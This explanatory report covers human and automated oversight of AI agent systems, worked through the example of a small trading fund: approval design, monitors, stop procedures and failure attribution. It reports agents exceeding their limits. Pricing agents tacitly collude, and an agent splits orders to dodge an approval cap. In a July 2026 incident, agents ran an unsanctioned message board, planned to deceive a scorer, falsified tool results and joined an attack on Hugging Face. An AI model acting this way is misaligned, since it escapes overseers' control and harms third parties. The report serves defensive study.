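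Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed, though practice may explain part of the gain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output, which would regularly give reviewers this kind of feedback and also measure d. If the fund plants 50 wrong orders over several months and its reviewer catches 35, the catch rate is 70%, give or take 13 points. The software must intercept the planted orders so that a mistaken approval never reaches the broker. The paper also suggests moving reviewers between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, to keep them alert.

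A better display does not replace deciding which actions a person must approve. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in the usual step-by-step trace. An interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

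If a reviewer's attention fades as they review more actions, sending them more can make the system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 actions of a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. In one version, the simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received all the actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a model screened the actions first and sent on only 64% of them, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

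The simulation involved no real reviewers, and its result follows largely from the fatigue it assumes, as Turan acknowledges. A fund therefore can't rely on the 64% figure and would have to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. A malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval under a policy that sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, but no chance under one that sent 26%.

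Turan also had a language model label the actions from three points of view. The "cautious" labels marked 45 of the 125 actions as safe to run without approval, while the "pragmatic" labels marked 87. A fund that tells its reviewers only to stop risky orders can expect similar disagreement, so it should define what counts as risky.

Another model can take over routine approvals, but it will make mistakes about what the user has agreed to. In an early test by Anthropic, the classifier that replaces the user's approval let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

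### Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable

In May 2026, developers, government institutes and academics met in Singapore and set out principles for managing the risks of agents. One is that human control should depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Under the same principle, agents earn autonomy by demonstrating reliability, after which approval requirements can relax.

The review calculation supports tying approval to risk and reversibility. A deletion that staff can undo for 48 hours has a small L, because catching the error later is nearly as good as preventing it. A completed withdrawal from the fund's account may be impossible to recover, in which case L is the whole amount. If only irreversible actions require approval, people may need to make few decisions. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared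 irreversible. At that rate, a system that takes 2,000 actions a day would need 16 approvals a day. However, nearly half of the classified calls were for software work, and the irreversible share would be much higher for an agent that mostly trades.

Relaxing approval requirements with experience is harder to do well, because a clean record may only mean that reviewers missed the errors. Suppose people have approved 300 orders and found no errors. If they would have caught every error, the fund can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If they would have caught only 20% of errors, that limit rises to about 5%, or 3 / (300 × 0.2). The fund should therefore check a sample of past orders against company filings and the broker's records before treating the clean record as evidence of reliability.

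Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reasoned that risks to people grow as users give up more control. Rare failures are hard to test for, which supports their argument, and a system without fixed constraints may also cause a kind of harm that is absent from its record.

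However, keeping a person in control protects people only if that person notices errors, and the experiments above give little reason to expect this when there are many actions to approve. The objection also does not apply to every agent that acts without approval of each step. The small fund's agents, for example, remain within predefined constraints because they cannot raise their own caps or give themselves new permissions.

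The two positions conflict most over actions that are irreversible and very harmful. If approval requirements relax with experience alone, a system with a long enough record could take even these actions without approval. A fund can avoid this by relaxing approval only where its caps already limit the loss to an acceptable amount. It might relax approval for orders below $5,000 after a good year, but always require a person to approve withdrawals and changes to the caps.

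### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A person can approve an action that looks harmless but completes something they had forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file called "report". The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

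Their remedy is to record where each file came from. Software outside the agent logs every tool call the agent makes. When the agent writes a new file, the software marks it as derived from everything that went into it. Before the agent sends the file, the approval screen shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and one sentence on the combined effect, such as "This attachment was built from individual invoices." The reviewer can open the log entries behind that sentence.

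Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
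| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first screen to the last, and most of the drop came from giving people the information. Organising it better lowered the rate by another eight percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about four. The new screen gave no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two screens.

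The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. Using the illustrative figures from the review calculation, and assuming each mistaken refusal costs $20, a review is worth about $2.35 net with the short description and $7.36 with the last screen. If a mistaken refusal costs $100, a review loses about $4 with either one. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably also catch a smaller share of them than these volunteers did, since on average half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe.

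The researchers also let the software block violations without asking anyone. With one small model, unsafe actions took effect in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100. They suggest that software should stop clear violations and send a person the cases where the record is incomplete. The fund could start by having its software track which outgoing documents derive from client data.

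### Refusals that fail and approvals that get lost

An agent system may carry out an action after a person rejects it, or fail to complete one after a person approves it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both decisions in simulated shop and banking systems, where an agent might cancel a customer's order or transfer money. The study traced each decision through the model and the program around it to the final change in the business records.

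The models followed refusals more reliably than they completed approved actions. In 300 pairs of cases that differed only in the person's answer, three models never carried out a refused action but left seven approved ones unfinished. They also left 68 of a further 3,300 approval episodes unfinished, about 2%. In one case, a person approved two cancellations, but the model carried out one and then asked again about the other. Some repeated questions were justified, for example when the model had found a price difference the person had not seen.

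The surrounding programs lost far more approved actions. Some workflows built with CrewAI, a framework for running teams of agents, paused for approval and then resumed without carrying out the approved step. The program had stored the approval but no longer scheduled the work, so 336 of 672 approved actions never happened. After the researchers repaired the scheduling, all 672 did. Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of two cancellations in every test where a single reply approved both, but it carried out both when they were approved in separate replies.

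Deng and colleagues studied refusals by replaying public workflows for n8n, a program that connects online services. Four of the 59 workflows they could compare carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three never checked the person's answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a post. The fourth followed the path for rejected items but recorded the item as "Approved". An auditor who checked only that each workflow had an approval step would have passed all four.

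The researchers selected cases and software conditions to expose faults, so these rates don't measure how often approval fails in ordinary use, but they are still a guide to what a fund should test. Deng and colleagues recommend running the same case twice from the same starting data, approving it once and rejecting it once, then checking what happened in the business records. The fund can do this with simulated orders before launch and after every software update.

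They also advise keeping a list of approved but unfinished work, on which the latest decision replaces earlier ones. Every evening the fund could compare that list with the broker's records. A lost approval can be as expensive as a bad trade. If a person approves the sale of 200 shares but the order disappears and the price falls by $5 a share, the fund loses $1,000 that the sale would have saved.

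### Actions that change after approval

An agent may also take a different action from the one the person approved. Suppose the reviewer approves an order for 200 shares, and the trader agent changes the quantity to 2,000 before sending it. Logging the approval will not prevent this if the agent holds the credential for placing orders with the broker.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose taking that credential away from the agent and giving it to a small separate program. When the reviewer approves an order, the system stores a fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits them. The program sends the order only if four conditions hold:

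1. The workflow went through the approval step that this kind of action requires.
2. The approval was made under the version of the rules and the state of the approval record fixed at the start of the workflow.
3. The order's fingerprint matches the approved one.
4. If the system reused an earlier decision or approved the order by an automatic rule, the rules allowed that for this case.

The program would block the order for 2,000 shares because its fingerprint would differ from the stored one. If the reviewer reduces an order to 150 shares, the system stores the fingerprint of the edited version, so only that version can go out.

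The evidence so far concerns the design's feasibility. On artificial workflows, the software that checks approval steps accepted correct plans and rejected those with a missing or wrong approval step. The researchers also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. They did not compare the design with an approval system in actual use. The design offers no protection if the agent can get the credential another way, as the coding agent did at PocketOS.

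An unchanged order can still become wrong when circumstances change. Deng and colleagues had a person approve a bank transfer on condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. Another authorised payment then went through before the transfer resumed. The transfer went ahead anyway in all four such cases with each of the three models. Comparing fingerprints would not have stopped it, because the transfer had not changed. The fund should also store the conditions of an approval, such as a minimum cash balance or an expiry time, and have the program check them again immediately before it acts.

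### Advice that only the client checks

A system that only advises clients may still need a person's approval, even though it places no orders, because sending advice is also an action. If nobody at the firm reads the advice first, the client is its only reviewer, and usually has less information than the firm's staff would. A client who receives a recommendation to sell a bond fund sees the conclusion and perhaps a few reasons, but not the documents the agents read or the objections they raised.

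Clients who need advice are often the least able to check it. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced participants, and checking code differs from checking financial advice, but knowledge of the subject probably matters in both. A bad recommendation also resembles a silent defect because no failed test or error message reveals it.

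Hossain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely too much on AI advice unless the explanations also made the advice easier to verify. A fluent paragraph about interest rates may therefore persuade the client without helping them check the recommendation. A more useful explanation would state the fund's yearly fee, link to the page where the client can confirm it, and show how the recommendation would change if the client needed the money in two years.

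Dissanayake and colleagues also point to research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help. Before displaying a recommendation, a firm could ask clients how much they could afford to lose, and delay the recommendation if it conflicts with their answer. This would take some of the client's time but give the firm information that its agents may lack.

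Whether the firm should have its own reviewer depends largely on how many clients receive the same advice. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1% of recommendations are wrong, that 80% of clients follow the advice they get, and that each client who follows wrong advice loses $200. A wrong recommendation sent to 1,000 clients would lose them $160,000 in total, so a reviewer who catches only 20% of errors would save an average of $320 per review. For advice to a single client, the same reviewer would save an average of 32 cents, much less than the $5 the review costs.

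Individual advice about small sums therefore needs cheaper protection, such as a fixed list of products that the system may recommend and a random sample of its advice for staff to read. But a person at the firm should read any recommendation to move a whole pension before the client does. If a mistake would cost the client $50,000, and the error rate and the chance that the client follows the advice are still 1% and 80%, a check by even that reviewer is worth $80.

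## Watching a running system for failures between agents

A person can judge every order correctly and still miss a failure in how the agents work together. Suppose one of a fund's agents buys 200 shares of a company at $50.05, and an hour later another agent sells 200 shares of the same company at $49.95. Each order may be reasonable by itself, but together they cost the fund $20 and leave its holdings unchanged. To catch this kind of failure, a person or a program has to watch the agents as a group while they run.

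*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six failures that can occur even when one organisation controls all the agents: errors that cascade from agent to agent, failed communication, weaknesses that similar models share, pressure to conform, wrong assumptions about other agents, and conflicting goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) also covers agents with different owners. It sorts the outcomes into miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals fail to work together; conflict, where agents' goals clash; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a way that people do not want.

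### How the failures arise and what they look like

If an analyst agent writes that a company's debt is "probably about $40 million", the next agent may drop the doubt and pass on "$40 million", and a third may base an order on it. Each repetition looks like confirmation. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose first agent misreads the format of a number. Other agents then buy materials, reorganise the factory and book trucks, and the company commits millions before a manager notices. A sign of this failure is a figure that appears in many messages but traces back to a single source.

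An agent may also give up a right answer because other agents disagree. Language models tend to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues point out that each agent that gives in adds to the pressure on the rest. A vote does not prevent this if the agents can see each other's votes or, as in the 44-agent allocation team, read all the reviews first. The sign is that agents change their answers without new evidence. For example, three of five agents might first answer "sell" and two "hold", then all five answer "hold" after a discussion in which nobody cited a new document. The unanimous result deserves little extra trust. The system can detect such changes only if it records each agent's answer before the discussion.

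Agents can share mistakes without any discussion, as the nine judges that Kohli tested did, especially if they run on the same model. In a fund, the sign would be several agents taking the same position at nearly the same time, but good evidence can also produce that pattern. To tell shared mistakes from good evidence, the fund can occasionally give all its agents a case whose answer it already knows.

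Agents may coordinate poorly because they use a word differently, as when a grid agent reports that a substation is "stable" and a communications agent tells the public that power is back. The surge in demand then causes a second blackout. Agents may also fail to allow for each other's actions, as when one orders a huge stock of game consoles while another raises their price by 250%. Or people may have given them conflicting goals. Reid and colleagues describe one agent that has to keep products in stock and another that has to keep cash free. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

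A program can count signs of these failures, such as repeated questions, duplicate orders and trades that cancel each other out. Orders just below a limit are especially informative. If 3% of the small fund's orders normally fall between $4,900 and its $5,000 limit, and that share suddenly rises to 30%, an agent may be getting around the limit.

### Many firms with similar models

Agents at different firms can also make the same mistake without ever exchanging a message. Suppose 50 funds each have a 10% chance of selling a certain share today. If they decide independently, five sell on average, and the chance that 25 or more sell is practically zero. If they all use the same model and the same news, the average is still five, but there is a 10% chance that all 50 sell at once.

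Financial authorities have repeatedly warned that AI could lead firms to act alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England said in *Financial Stability in Focus* that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and react in the same way under stress, amplifying shocks. In October the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries, warned of herd-like behaviour if too many institutions used the same models and specialised hardware (Insurance Journal, 2025). The board consulted on the subject again in June 2026, this time also covering shared data, according to The Asian Banker. The same month, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could "amplify volatility in stress" (The Next Web, 2026).

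These warnings describe what could happen but do not measure how likely it is. The Bank of England is running simulations to find out, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The closest to direct evidence so far is small in scale, such as the hour in which nearly half of DX Terminal Pro's active vaults bought the same token.

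Choosing different providers may not be enough to prevent herding. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an industry group that advises the Bank noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could cause correlated failures even where the models differ. A workshop report published by OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor, adds that separate models may be trained on similar data or read similar data once in use. A single fund can't see other firms' orders, so brokers, exchanges and regulators are better placed to watch for herding. The fund can still test what it would lose if it had to sell when everyone else was selling.

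### Pricing agents that avoid competing

Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement or communication, which economists call tacit collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models do this by having two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself for the next round. Each agent was told to maximize long-run profit, but was not told to cooperate, how demand worked, or that its rival was a computer program.

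The competitive price in this market was 1.47, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both sellers would have charged 1.92. Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first included the point that a lower price usually sells more, and prices in the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69. The second emphasized profit instead, and prices were higher, sometimes above 1.92, with total profits close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 they repeated the second version with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, 22% above the competitive level.

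The agents' notes suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and continued from there. The agents then set substantially higher prices. They also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices over several rounds, which makes undercutting less attractive.

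One objection is that real competitors differ more than two copies of the same agent. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that two similar, patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one agent cared only about short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. It was 36% with three sellers but 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one only reduced the gap to 21%, because the smaller one followed the larger one's price.

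The degree of collusion also depends on the model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four providers, at their lowest reasoning setting. Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Only the market with one agent from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. A seller therefore can't assume that using a different provider from its competitors will prevent collusion.

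How a firm sets up its agent can also decide the outcome. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw the raw history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Prices moved toward the competitive level when the agents facing each other worked from summaries of their own profits and updated less often. The researchers avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

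Researchers also dispute whether high prices in such experiments reflect coordination. Lee cites work on older learning algorithms, some of which may have kept prices high only because they had not explored enough alternatives. The experiment with replaced notes is some evidence against that explanation for language models. Customers pay the higher price whatever the cause. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one length of time. As evidence from outside the laboratory, Lee cites German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software was not based on language models.

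Telling agents not to collude seems to be a weak remedy. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor worked even better. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), where agents choose how much to sell, outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not.

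A monitor looking for tacit collusion should look mainly at prices. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) concludes that reading the agents' reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, the agents mentioned a price war in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans. A better sign is that prices stay high even though a seller would profit immediately from a cut. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. Sellers may have lawful reasons not to cut prices, so this sign justifies an investigation rather than an automatic stop.

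A small fund that trades at market prices has little power of this kind, but one that bids in auctions with few bidders might have more. Fish and colleagues also tested pairs of bidding agents. The average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions stressed lower payments and 0.6% when they stressed winning.

### The message board of July 2026

The pricing agents could affect each other only through prices. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test whether they could exploit known weaknesses in software. About 1,200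 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

The main events were:

- **26 June:** Agents were already leaving messages for each other on an internal OpenAI service.
- **4 July:** Their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages.
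- **7 July:** OpenAI approved a restart of the tests.
- **8 July:** Agents began a new board in the evening. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
- **11 July:** The attack on Hugging Face grew rapidly, and most agents then active on the board joined it.
- **12 July:** Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment. METR does not know why.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents.

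The apparent motive was to pass the test. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), an account by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a universal way to cheat. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject such answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI was not running that check, and the answers would have passed. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. A language model made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them closely.

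The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That looks like conformity, but the agents also shared a goal, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. A monitor that assumes each agent works only for its own score would have trouble explaining this.

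The outage on 4 July was a sign of trouble that people could see without reading any transcripts. Erasing the messages did not stop the agents from communicating, since a new board appeared soon after the restart. More than two days then passed before the attack gathered pace, which would have been enough time for someone to act on a sharp rise in messages between agents that were meant to work alone.

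METR found no agent that had alerted a person, and only three to six that had considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they saw no way to do it. A builder should give agents a simple way to report problems, but should not assume that all is well when they report nothing. At least 96 of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small tests. A monitor therefore needs records that the agents can't change.

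METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, though the same model also ran about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and other language models used as monitors may do the same. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. The case is also weak evidence of how often ordinary systems would behave this way, because most of the agents ran on an unusually persistent research model, OpenAI had switched off its cyber-misuse filters for the test, and many tasks were impossible.

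### What to log and what should trigger a response

The log of routing decisions already records which agent worked when, and on which model. To watch the agents as a group, the fund also needs to log:

- every message between agents, with its sender, recipients, time and cited documents
- each agent's first answer, before it reads the others' answers
- all orders and price changes on a single timeline, including rejected ones
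- every use of storage that several agents can reach, and every outside connection.

The software should write this log where the agents cannot edit it. It can then respond to certain patterns without waiting for a person. The thresholds below are examples.

| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Ten messages repeat a figure that has only one source | Hold orders that depend on the figure until someone checks the source |
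| Two or more agents change their answers without new evidence | Hold the decision and show a person both sets of answers |
| 40% of the agents buy the same asset within an hour | Reject further purchases of that asset |
| Orders cancel each other out or cluster just below a limit | Hold them and check their combined effect against the limit |
| Prices stay well above a simulated competitive level for a week | Ask a person to investigate |
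| An agent uses a channel that nobody approved | Close the channel and stop every agent that could have used it |

The last trigger should get the strongest response, because an unapproved channel can make the other checks useless. For example, agents that have exchanged messages elsewhere can submit matching "first answers" that are not independent. Before going live, the fund should apply the triggers to logs from normal days and count how often each would have fired.

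### Five harmful actions among 10,000

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose the agents take 10,000 actions a day, five of which are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- real alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false alerts: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

That makes about 104 alerts, of which four or five are real. At five minutes each, checking them takes almost nine hours.

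Raising the detection rate to 99% would barely change this, since there would still be about 105 alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 14 or 15 alerts, nearly a third of them real. A second monitor that rechecks each alert can have a similar effect. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, about 14 alerts remain, but the two monitors together miss about one harmful action a day instead of one every two days.

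The response to an alert has to take these numbers into account. If every alert stopped the whole system for ten minutes, the day's 104 alerts would stop it for more than 17 hours. Holding only the suspicious action is much cheaper. If each false alarm then costs $20 in delay, the 100 false alarms cost $2,000 a day, and preventing 4.5 errors of $2,000 each saves $9,000. At $100 per false alarm, the delays would cost $10,000, more than the prevented errors would have cost.

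Activity that involves many agents is easier to detect than a single bad action because it leaves more traces. A monitor that detects an unsanctioned message only 1% of the time would have about a 1 in 150,000 chance of missing all 1,188 messages from the July board's first three hours, if its misses were independent. But if the monitor does not cover the place where the agents write, it will miss every message. Monitors of this kind have had gaps, so a day without alerts does not prove that nothing went wrong.

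### Who stops the agents, and how fast

How quickly someone must be able to stop the system depends on how much damage it can do in the meantime:

possible exposure = orders per minute × minutes until the stop × largest order

The small fund places 200 orders in a trading day of six and a half hours, or about one every two minutes. If the person on duty takes 15 minutes to react, about eight more orders go out. At $5,000 each, they total $40,000, or 40% of the fund's money. To keep this below $10,000, trading has to stop within about four minutes. Few people can reliably react that fast all day, so software should pause trading automatically and leave the decision to restart to a person.

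Everyone who watches the system should be able to stop it, because a mistaken pause usually does little harm compared with a failure that continues. Only a few named people should be able to restart it, and only after they have read the alert and found its cause. At least one of them should be reachable whenever the agents run.

The stop must also work without the agents' cooperation, so the program should withdraw the broker credential and then end the agents' runs. In the July case, one agent that had lost its access considered getting a new credential before deciding to wait.

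Stopping one agent may not end a group failure. The agent that started the July board passed its notes to another agent with a larger budget, which then directed many of the others. The fund should therefore stop all the agents that exchanged messages with the suspicious one and freeze their shared notes, because agents in the next run could otherwise pick up the plan from them.

Stopping the agents can cause losses. If they have bought shares but not yet placed the trade that would offset the risk, a halt leaves the fund exposed. The program should block new orders and cancel unfilled ones, but leave the protective exit orders in place at the broker. A person can then decide whether to close the remaining positions. The fund can practise this in a simulated account and measure how long each step takes.

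After the stop, the fund can restore the agents' notes from a saved copy and send clients a correction, but it cannot recall confidential data that has left its systems, or easily find and repay every customer who paid too much while pricing agents kept prices high. An alarm after actions like these comes too late, so the software has to hold them before they take effect.

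## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Once the fund has stopped its agents, it needs to know what to repair. The agent whose action caused the visible loss is often not the one to repair, because it may have correctly carried out a faulty proposal. *MAESTRO* (2026) also reports that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without an error message, so the fund may not have one to start from.

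Investigators tend to blame later steps. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a simulated rehabilitation clinic and had a language model read the whole log to find them. In 180 runs, the fault involved the doctor agent that starts the process. The model identified it correctly in three of those runs. In the others, it typically blamed a later component or found no fault.

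Overlapping roles make the search harder, because two agents that should both check a source may each rely on the other to do it. Dynamic routing also makes it harder. If Monday's proposal went through a legal specialist and Tuesday's went straight to the risk agent, the fund can't find the fault by comparing the same step on both days.

### One wrong trade, traced backwards

Suppose the fund's agents buy 80 shares at $50. Over the next week the price falls to $40 as investors react to the company's rising debt, and the fund loses $800. The run had four steps:

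1. The document search returned last quarter's report from its cache, with debt of $40 million. A newer report put the debt at $90 million.
2. The analyst agent overlooked the date on the first page and proposed buying because debt was low.
3. The risk agent compared the $4,000 purchase with the fund's limits and let it through.
4. The trader agent placed the order.

The fund can work backwards and ask at each step whether a single correction would have prevented the loss. The trader agent could have prevented it by refusing the order, but it made no mistake, since its job was to execute approved proposals. Whether the risk agent made a mistake depends on its instructions. It did its job if it only had to check the size of the purchase, but if it had to confirm that figures came from the latest report, a correct check would have prevented the loss. The analyst agent could have noticed the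 date and asked for the new report, and the search tool could have refreshed its cache.

Up to three corrections would therefore each have prevented the loss, and researchers disagree on which one to call the cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, choose the earliest agent mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success, which here is the analyst's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, choose the point at which failure became inevitable. If the risk agent were explicitly assigned to catch old figures, they would hold it responsible, because the error was still recoverable until that agent's step.

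The fund can fix the problem without settling this. Software that rejects any report except the newest would keep outdated reports out of every later proposal, whichever agent fails to check the date.

Some failures contain no wrong action to find. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used replays to look for the earliest database change that made the correct result impossible to reach. Most of the failures had no such change, because the agent had left something undone. In a fund, the equivalent is that no agent ordered a sale that was needed.

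### Fourteen kinds of failure

A builder with many failures to explain can start by sorting them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a classification of failures developed from 150 traces. Human annotators applied it consistently, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then used OpenAI's o1 model to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

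| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
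| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These are shares of all labelled failures, so the top figure does not mean that 15.7% of runs repeat steps. The traces also come from models that are now old, so the shares may have changed.

The classification describes the kind of failure better than its origin. An annotator would probably file the wrong trade under insufficient checking, which does not identify the cache as the origin. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that builders cannot tell from a system's design which of the 14 failure modes it is most likely to show. They have to label the system's failures to find out.

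### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang and colleagues built a test called Who&When, in which a model must name the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. The test has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours on the reference answers, about 27 minutes per run, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

GPT-4o used three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table averages the published scores over both kinds of system in the test, with and without the task's correct answer.

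| Method | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline scores, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once was the best method for finding the agent but was worse than guessing for finding the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

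The methods were more useful across many failures. In the one hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent most often responsible. A fund that diagnoses 50 failures this way may learn which agent to repair first, even if many individual answers are wrong.

### Better scores in 2026

Later tests gave models more information or used planted faults, whose origin is known. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three systems and stored what each agent read as well as what it wrote. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also planted faults in a twelve-agent version of the TradingAgents system and had the agents vote on which component was responsible. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults in artificial workflows. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined several such tests, including AFTraj, which contains both planted and natural failures.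 The table compares leading results with those of 2025.

| Test | Failures | Agent or component correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| AFTraj, in Xu and Gao | Natural | – | 54.5% |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, trading | Planted | 85.3% | – |
| Zhu and Pu | Planted | 97.7% | 97.2% |

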